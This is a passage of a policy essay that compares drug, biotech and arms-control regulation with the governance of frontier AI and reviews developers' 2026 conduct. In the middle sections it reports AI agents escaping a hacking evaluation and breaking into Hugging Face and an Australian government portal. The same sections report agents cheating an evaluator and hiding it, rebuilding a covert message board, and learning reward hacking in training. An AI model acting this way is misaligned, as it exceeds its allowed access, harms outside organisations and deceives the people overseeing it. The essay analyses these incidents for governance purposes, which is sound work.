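- Patients wasted at most $100–150 million a year less on ineffective drugs, and probably less than half that, because doctors soon stopped prescribing many of them anyway.

The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on everything Americans spent on drugs. Peltzman thought the law, which was meant to separate good drugs from bad, had much the same effect as an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had.

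His estimate leaves out drug safety, which he covered in a separate work, and he grants that his method is inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs. The number of new drugs was also falling before the law, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. In his model, the market explains that fall, but if the model is wrong, the same slump could explain part of the later shortage. A 1981 study by Wiggins, which used a longer run of data, also found that regulation raised costs and reduced the number of new drugs, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020). There is therefore fairly good evidence that the law reduced innovation, but the size of the net loss is less certain.

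### How strict approval should be

Peltzman asked whether the law as a whole did more good than harm. A regulator would find it more useful to know how much proof to demand for each kind of drug. A standard American trial allows a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that does not work, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, looked for the chance that would minimise the total harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones.

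A regulator can harm patients by approving a useless drug that has side effects or by rejecting a good one that would have relieved their disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo measured both harms on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). The side effects of medical treatment score 0.07 on average and pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, so wrongly rejecting a drug for pancreatic cancer does about ten times as much harm per patient as wrongly approving one. For prostate cancer, which scores 0.05, wrongly approving a drug is slightly worse.

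| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5 per cent limit on the chance that an ineffective drug passes its trial is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the 2015 calculation and too lax for the other five. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives similar ranges for the best limit, 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. The best trial size also varies. Every extra patient delays a good drug for everyone else, so the 2015 calculation puts 1,027 people in each group of a trial for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer.

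These figures assume that half of the drugs that reach a trial work. If fewer do, regulators should be stricter. The calculation also assumes that every drug has the same average side effects, so it would not reveal the danger of another thalidomide. Still, it is a good argument against calling a regulator simply too slow or too hasty, because the same rule can be both.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind children and leave them unable to fight infections. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) calculates what India lost by not growing the rice, using an estimate that the deficiency killed about 71,600 young children there a year.

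"The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition" assumes that Indian farmers could have begun planting the vitamin A-enriched rice in 2002, and uses a pessimistic forecast of its benefits. On that forecast, the rice would save 204,000 healthy years of life a year, about 9 per cent of those lost to vitamin A deficiency in India. The total over ten years is 2.04 million, or 1.42 million at a discount rate of 3 per cent.

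They also worked out how much harm the Indian government must have feared for the delay to make sense. Waiting can be rational if the rice might do irreversible damage and better evidence is on its way. In their model, a government should wait only if it puts the possible damage above

B × (r + (1 − q) × h) / (r + h)

where B is the net benefit of introducing the rice now, r is the discount rate, h is the rate at which the question gets settled and q is the chance that the fears prove groundless. With a year of healthy life valued at only $500, B is about $2.76 billion. If the government expects an answer in about ten years and thinks the fears are as likely to be groundless as not, the threshold is $1.7 billion, or 85 times what it would cost to introduce the rice. Wesseler and Zilberman take this as a measure of the power of the rice's opponents.

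That inference works only if the government was holding back a finished product, and the anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover say it was not. *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that as late as 2016 the rice had not succeeded in test plots in the Philippines, where the leading research took place, and that its developers had not applied for approval there. Activists had destroyed one small plot out of many. In *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2020), Stone and Glover call the idea that the rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly". They add that many families with deficient children have no land to grow it on, and that the Philippines had already halved childhood deficiency with conventional nutrition programmes.

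Wesseler and Zilberman replied to earlier critics in *Golden Rice* (2016) that experienced breeders had expected the rice to be ready in 2002 and that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Because regulators approve each insertion of the genes separately, breeders had to cross a single modified plant into local varieties, when they might otherwise have modified many varieties at once. Emil Javier, a Filipino plant breeder quoted in *Golden Rice's unfulfilled promise*, blames both the technology and the regulators' lengthy procedures.

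If both sides are partly right, regulation caused some loss, but less than the headline estimate. For example, if regulation caused three of the ten years of delay, India lost about 600,000 healthy years of life as a result, before discounting. Nobody has established how much of the delay regulation actually caused. The critics' evidence comes mainly from the Philippines. India had a worse deficiency and no comparable success with other methods. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

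### Mistakes that people see

An official who approves a dangerous drug can expect photographs of injured patients, a public inquiry and perhaps the end of a career. Officials rarely face any of this for holding back a good drug, because the people who die without it seldom know that it could have saved them. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for stopping thalidomide. A reviewer who approved a blood-pressure pill a year early would be very unlikely to get one, though the early approval might save more people.

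Between 1963 and 1973, the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure, while new ones kept appearing in Britain, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*. High blood pressure is a leading cause of strokes, so some Americans probably died for lack of those drugs, but nobody could say who they were. Attempts to find out whether the FDA approves drugs too readily or rejects them too readily have had an "exceedingly chilly" reception among policymakers, according to an essay from the Cato Institute.

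Regulators therefore have a personal reason to be too cautious. Montazerhodjat and Lo find that American approval standards give more weight to avoiding wrong approvals than wrong rejections, although their model recommends this for mild diseases. Opponents of a technology are also seldom held accountable for delay. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* is a rare attempt to do so, but it relies on the estimate of 1.42 million life-years. That estimate depends so much on when the rice would have been ready that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for it.

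Companies tend to make the opposite mistake. Grünenthal earned money every month thalidomide stayed on sale, while families bore most of the harm. It is therefore better to correct regulators' bias by making them count the harm caused by delay than by leaving the decision to the seller.

### Covid-19 vaccines

In 2020, when the deaths from delay were on the news every evening, regulators moved faster. Chinese scientists published the coronavirus's genome in January. Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, and the United States followed nine days later. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

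Companies and regulators saved time in several ways:

- **Overlapping trials.** Companies usually finish a small trial and study the results before they pay for a larger one. In 2020 they combined stages, and began large trials while they were still following the first volunteers.
- **Early manufacturing.** Companies made millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments covered much of the financial risk, so a failure would have wasted money without exposing the public to a bad vaccine.
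- **Faster review.** British and European regulators examined data as they arrived, without waiting for a complete file. The FDA took three weeks to decide on Pfizer's application.
- **Shorter follow-up.** For emergency use, the FDA accepted a median of two months of observation after the last dose. Full approval, which required about six months, came in August 2021.

Only the last of these meant deciding with less evidence. Pfizer still ran a trial with about 44,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. Of the 170 who fell ill with Covid-19, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 had received the vaccine. So many people were catching the virus that the trial produced a clear result within months. Scientists had also spent years before 2020 studying related viruses and the technology behind the vaccine.

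*Peltzman Revisited*, which applies Peltzman's kind of analysis to recent policy, finds that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines had "unprecedented net benefits". Even so, around 2,000 Americans a day were dying of the disease during the FDA's three-week review. A faster decision would probably have saved some of them, but only a small fraction, because doses were scarce and took weeks to give protection.

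American officials soon became cautious again. In April 2021, they suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days after six of the nearly seven million people who had received it developed a rare blood clot, then allowed it again with a warning. Whether or not the suspension was wise, they could easily reverse it.

The FDA's response to Covid-19 is the best evidence that a slow institution can act in months while keeping its most important test. But the FDA already had trained reviewers, decades of practice and the legal power to authorise drugs in an emergency. A government that must first create the agency can't act as quickly just by deciding to.

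### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a laboratory might accidentally create a new disease, for example by giving common gut bacteria the genes of a virus that causes tumours in animals. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the group. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied, although no law required them to.

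The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, with stricter rules for riskier experiments, and that a few experiments should still wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these ideas, which bound the researchers it funded. The NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by bacteria, the first drug produced with the new technique.

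*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists Asilomar among fifty older ways of checking powerful people and technologies. In its reading, the rules mattered more than the pause. The scientists also had a limited set of experiments to stop and a specific task to finish before resuming, which many proposals for an AI pause lack.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, although the matter went far beyond their technical expertise. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory accidents. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of residents studied it. The board recommended that the work go ahead with extra precautions. This slower,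 more public process reached much the same answer as the scientists had, with a few months' further delay in one city.

The moratorium is weaker evidence about whether rivals would also pause. The researchers asked to postpone experiments belonged to a small profession that relied largely on public money, and few companies yet cared about the work. The moratorium did not stop the Soviet Union from building a secret biological weapons programme in the same years and later using genetic engineering in it. The feared accidents never happened, even after the rules were loosened, so nobody can show that the pause prevented one.

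### Inspectors at missile sites

Rivals have sometimes agreed to check each other. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet government accepted a much larger cut because both sides would end up with none.

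The United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's inspectors count missiles, watch their destruction and visit former bases at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Americans also kept a permanent watch at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The two governments were still enemies with thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the treaty to show that it isn't naive for rivals to check each other.

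Negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty first met in November 1981 and took six years to reach agreement, including more than a year when the Soviet side walked out. Inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

The treaty supports the view that two governments can slow an arms race without trusting each other, but its conditions were favourable. Missiles are large, and inspectors could count them and watch workers cut them up. Both sides also kept many other nuclear weapons, so a hidden missile could not have decided the contest. And six years of negotiation would far outlast an American lead in AI of about three months.

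### Where the comparison with AI breaks

Rosenbacke and colleagues say that all fifty of their examples involved something that moved more slowly than frontier AI, stayed within one country's borders, and posed risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo. The INF treaty is an obvious exception to the claim about borders. The children thalidomide injured never recovered, but new injuries stopped within months of the drug's withdrawal. A company can't withdraw an AI system that has escaped its control, or a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

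Kelsey's delay also worked because thalidomide was already on sale in other countries, and the United States could learn from the harm it caused there. Waiting helps in this way only if the harm stays in the countries that went first. If an AI system killed or disempowered everyone, no country would be able to learn from the failure.

Regulators can also test a drug on volunteers before anyone sells it. An AI system, unlike a drug, may recognise a test and plan around it. If the danger starts inside the company developing the system, it would come before the stage at which a drug regulator normally steps in.

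Finally, in most of these cases waiting did not give a rival a lasting advantage. India could delay Golden Rice without falling permanently behind another country, and a biologist who observed the moratorium might at worst lose a discovery to a competitor. A frontier AI developer that waits, however, could lose its place to a company that takes fewer precautions.

Some of these differences strengthen the case for slower institutions, and others weaken it. Irreversible harm calls for stricter approval, for the same reason that Montazerhodjat and Lo demand more proof when a wrong approval does more damage. Fast rivals make it harder for any single country to be strict. The harm from delay carries over from medicine to AI almost unchanged, since patients who die waiting for an AI-designed drug would be as invisible as those who died waiting for a blood-pressure pill.

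Much of AI is fairly similar to earlier technologies. If a hospital uses a model to read X-rays, doctors can test it first, its mistakes affect that hospital's patients, and the hospital can switch it off. For products like this, the history of drug approval is a fairly good guide, and Peltzman's warning about too much caution applies. That history is a much poorer guide to whether a company should let AI systems take over its research.

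## What the fastest developers have done with their discretion

How the frontier developers have behaved is more direct evidence about whether to trust them with that decision. In 2026 they chose when to hold a model back, whether to stop a test, whom to tell about an accident and which of their own promises to keep, and nobody outside could overrule them. Some of these choices were careful and cost money, and others exposed strangers to harm.

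### A model kept off the market

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company would not offer it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. This gave defenders about two months' head start before 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The release included safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

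No law required Anthropic to limit access to Mythos, and it gave up two months of general sales by doing so. It is less clear how much danger the public avoided. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The decision was careful, but Anthropic alone judged the danger, chose who could have the model and decided when the wait should end, with no say from the public.

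### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI's most serious known failure of the year happened while it was testing how well its agents could hack. Some agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's own account. In late May an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission and using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop.

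In mid-July Hugging Face reported a break-in. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). By then the models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also reached a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and an account at a service that OpenAI did not name. On 19 July they gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

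Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. When OpenAI wiped their message board, the agents built a new one within days. Engineers saw the first signs in May but did not understand their wider significance until an audit in July.

The decision of 27 June is the most telling part of the episode. OpenAI would probably have lost little more than some time by stopping the test. Hugging Face would surely have wanted it stopped, but nobody there knew that OpenAI was making the choice. In OpenAI's defence, the staff did not know what would follow, and the company has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Afterwards it published a detailed technical report, brought in the non-profit evaluator METR to investigate, paused some work on its models and delayed the release of its next one, Astra.

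Experts disagree about how much to blame the company and how much to blame the technology. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, found fault with both in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that the way developers now train agents can give them goals nobody intended, and that the agents may then break safety rules on purpose and hide it. It warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could stop a more capable system.

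Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated corporate misconduct as a technical mystery. They would rather rely on corporate liability, which courts already understand. One of OpenAI's findings fits both the panel's reading and theirs. In some training runs, agents earned rewards after completing tasks in ways nobody had intended, which can teach them to do it again. OpenAI chose that training, and the resulting agents were harder to control.

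In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during tests. That makes it harder to blame the breach mainly on one company's carelessness, which a more careful company could avoid and the threat of lawsuits might reduce. It also weakens the case for leaving the decision to whichever developer seems most responsible.

### Ninety-two days to reach the prime minister

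On 19 June, between OpenAI's first signs of trouble and the alert, another of its agents broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent retrieved data that were not public, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

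| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

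Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Most of the delay was OpenAI's. The company took nearly eight weeks to find the breach, which is at least partly excusable because it was reviewing billions of agent runs. It then knew for at least 29 days before it told the agency, by writing to an address for security tips from the public. The government took another nine days to tell Albanese.

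However, nothing in the released timeline suggests that Australian officials had noticed the breach themselves. If OpenAI had not searched its old records, or had kept quiet about what it found, they might never have learned of it. The company deserves some credit for disclosing the breach, though also some blame for the timing. OpenAI alone decided when a foreign government could start protecting its own system. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

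### Companies that search find more

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic published these findings.

Ranking companies by the number of incidents they admit to penalises those that look for incidents and publish them. Suppose two developers have each had 20 incidents. One searches all its records and publishes all 20, while the other searches a tenth of its records and publishes the two it finds. The second looks ten times safer, though it has been no more careful and knows far less about its own systems. A third developer that never searches will have no incidents to report. OpenAI and Anthropic have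 published more than most companies, so the public knows more about their failures than about those of companies that have disclosed little.

The published cases therefore show only the minimum number at each company, and they are a poor basis for comparing companies. They also show that disclosure depends on a company's mood and circumstances. OpenAI spoke about the Hugging Face case after the victim had gone public, and Anthropic looked for cases because a rival had been embarrassed. The companies could be compared if they all had to search and report on the same terms, but no developer can impose that duty on the others.

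### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

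Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI possible to monitor, and the researchers wrote in an open letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing any material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

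Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and working on safety does not make a leak harmless. People who have just lost their jobs also have an interest in a flattering explanation. But even if OpenAI's account is true, the dismissals can do damage, because an employee who does not know which conversation with METR broke the rules will probably say less to the next evaluator. Embedded evaluators are the main safeguard that OpenAI and Anthropic offer, and they learn much of what they know from a company's staff.

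### The promise to stop

Anthropic once promised to temporarily pause training more powerful models if its models advanced faster than its ability to take the precautions they required, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which sorted models into levels of danger and set precautions for each.

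On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer included the promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update so far. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote of no longer tying the company to the mast.

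Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop because competitors were close. This is a serious reason, but Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and the purpose of a binding promise is to hold when the company that made it wants to break it. A promise to stop is most useful to the public when competitors are close.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will now release a model whenever its own arguments convince it that the benefits exceed the risks. But he credits the company for saying so openly, which he considers more honest than silently breaking its promise or changing the policy just before a release.

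OpenAI had already made its own rules more flexible in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies' precautions now depend partly on what their least careful serious competitor does.

In place of the promise, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, reports on risk and rules for outside review of those reports. Some of this is useful. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding holes in the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders who search for such holes for rewards. Anthropic reached the goal in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.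 Meeting a research goal early suggests effort and competence, but it is little evidence of what the company would do if it missed an important goal and a rival was about to overtake it.

The policy also changes often. Anthropic (2026) lists five versions between February and July, about one every five weeks. Some of the changes may have made the policy stricter, so the number of versions alone doesn't show that it has weakened. But outsiders cannot rely for long on rules the company changes this often.

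Anthropic's lobbying caused a similar dispute in October, after a draft of its proposed AI law leaked. Safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Six weeks later, Amodei was asking for a law that could block the training of a model whose safety had not kept up with its capability. The criticism may or may not have changed his mind, but the company took a better position after outsiders had read the draft.

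### The delays of November

Nine months after dropping its promise to stop, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, although it had not promised to do so. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that Amodei will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January. He calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

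Anthropic has promised a 14-day wait during which it may use a new frontier model for safety and security work, but not to make later models more capable. Of all Anthropic's steps, this one comes closest to the case of a company whose new model can help build the next, because it restricts the company's own use of the model before any customer is involved.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The newsletter writer Michael Parekh lists further measures in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior people. It had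 also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Moving senior researchers is harder to fake than publishing an essay, because those researchers cannot improve the next model while they work on its safeguards. But Parekh notes that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic can end them as freely as it ended its 2023 promise.

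### Too short or too dangerous

Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait hardly worth discussing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude will lead to an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop. Six 14-day waits would postpone the disaster by only 84 days, even if nobody made any progress during them. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but he now thinks he should have said 85 instead of 50.

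Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first, but will not adopt one alone. Häggström considers this indefensible. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He belongs to a camp that wants developers to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Scott Alexander argued against that policy in *Against SURA*, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have written replies defending the policy.

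Leavy and other opponents of a slowdown think any American delay would help China. Even Rosenbacke and colleagues, who are much more worried about the speed of development, think a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Amodei accepts a version of this argument and rejects a complete stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

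Häggström's 84 days of waiting are close to the three-month lead over China that Raschka measured. If all progress stopped during the waits, they would use up most of that lead and still be too short to solve a hard problem. In practice, other research would continue, and Lifland expects a delay of only a few weeks. The warning about China is weak if the delay is that short. Häggström's complaint is stronger, since hardly anyone who expects a catastrophe thinks a few extra weeks would prevent it.

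The case for a much longer unilateral stop is more evenly balanced. It would help if it shocked governments into acting, or if rivals slowed down too, as they partly do in Gan's model of three competing companies, but it would do harm if a less careful developer took the lead. Nobody has tried it, so the record of 2026 can't show which would happen. The company may still learn from the 14-day wait, for example whether its researchers can go without their best tool for two weeks and whether anyone outside could check that they did.

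### The race to the top

Anthropic's main defence of its place at the frontier is that a careful leader makes everyone else more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and explains how it works in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few people do this, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees similar effects among customers and in the media.

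This account comes from the person whose strategy is in question. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to work at Anthropic may praise its practices to fit in, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care. He still expects the mechanism's effects to be good on the whole.

Some evidence from outside the company fits the theory. In September, soon after Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, and the White House accord later recommended similar steps. Anthropic published its safety policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within about eight months, although governments were asking for such policies at the time.

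The practices that spread, such as publishing a policy or admitting evaluators, take some money and courage but don't require a company to give up its place in the race. A promise to stop training could require that, and Anthropic gave up its promise in order to keep up with rivals that had sped ahead. By early December, rivals had had less than a week to respond to the delays announced on 30 November. If OpenAI and Google adopted similar delays, that would be the best evidence so far that a leader can influence others to restrain themselves even when doing so could set them back in the race.

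The leader may also speed up the race. Amodei writes that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks the example then has less force. The July search of test records gives Mowshowitz's point some support, because Anthropic followed OpenAI's example when OpenAI was not regarded as a leader in safety.

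Whether the trade is worth it depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose Anthropic's example leads the industry to take precautions that cut the probability of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 18, but competition from Anthropic makes dangerous systems arrive a year sooner. If researchers would have used that year to remove 5 per cent of the 20 per cent risk, the probability without Anthropic would have been 19 per cent, so the company has done some good. If they would have removed 20 per cent of it, the probability would have been 16 per cent, and Anthropic has made everyone less safe. METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as a year ago, largely with the help of AI, which suggests that its effect on speed could be large. But rivals might have moved nearly as fast without it.

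### When restraint costs more

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delays. Other news may have moved them, but investors evidently did not expect six weeks of caution to ruin the company. This is encouraging because it suggests that markets will tolerate some restraint, but it also makes the delays weaker evidence of Anthropic's character.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer is trustworthy. If a delay would barely hurt its business and would bring good publicity, a trustworthy developer would accept it nine times in ten and an untrustworthy one six times in ten. Seeing the developer accept the delay should then raise the observer's confidence to only 60 per cent. If the delay would hurt the business so much that an untrustworthy developer would accept it only one time in ten, while a trustworthy one still would nine times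 in ten, confidence should rise to 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's restraint so far is closer to the first case than to the second.

Restraint will probably become harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the developers' investors are betting on speed. By November Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing. A company with commitments that large has less freedom to hold back its best model for half a year.

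Failures under easy conditions are more informative, because a company that errs when caution requires little sacrifice has no obvious reason to do better when it requires more. The staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June could have stopped one test. As far as anyone knows, they let it continue because they misjudged what they were seeing, not out of greed. Time to investigate might have corrected that mistake, but good intentions would not have. A company that lets AI accelerate its research leaves its staff less time to work out what each alert means.

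## How fast AI institutions have acted

Governments also have to understand a technology that changes while they study it. How much it changes before a law takes effect depends on how fast AI develops and how fast the institution acts.

### A hundredfold in two years

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach, tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays skilled people to do software tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

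If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 6.7 times while a law spends two years going from first draft to entry into force. That multiplies task length by about 100. If AI can do 27-hour tasks when someone drafts the law, it can do 2,700-hour tasks when the law takes effect, each equal to more than a year of full-time work for one person.

The forecast depends heavily on the rate. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time for task length of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over two years, those rates would multiply task length by about 13, 48 and 300. A legislator who plans for a hundredfold rise could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more in either direction.

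Errors in timing the human workers matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

A hundredfold rise in task length does not make AI a hundred times more capable or dangerous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the times were new to each project, so an experienced employee might need far less than 27 hours for a "27-hour" task. The same proportional increase can also be harder to achieve at longer task lengths. Fithian (2026),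 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Models are also weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

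The writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks the trend badly overstates what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares it with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. Extending METR's trend to September gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes, both measured at a success rate of 80 per cent. The internal figures would be too low if some of the real tasks are impossible for anyone, as they may be, and Anthropic has not published comparable data. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, legislators have more time than the hundredfold figure suggests.

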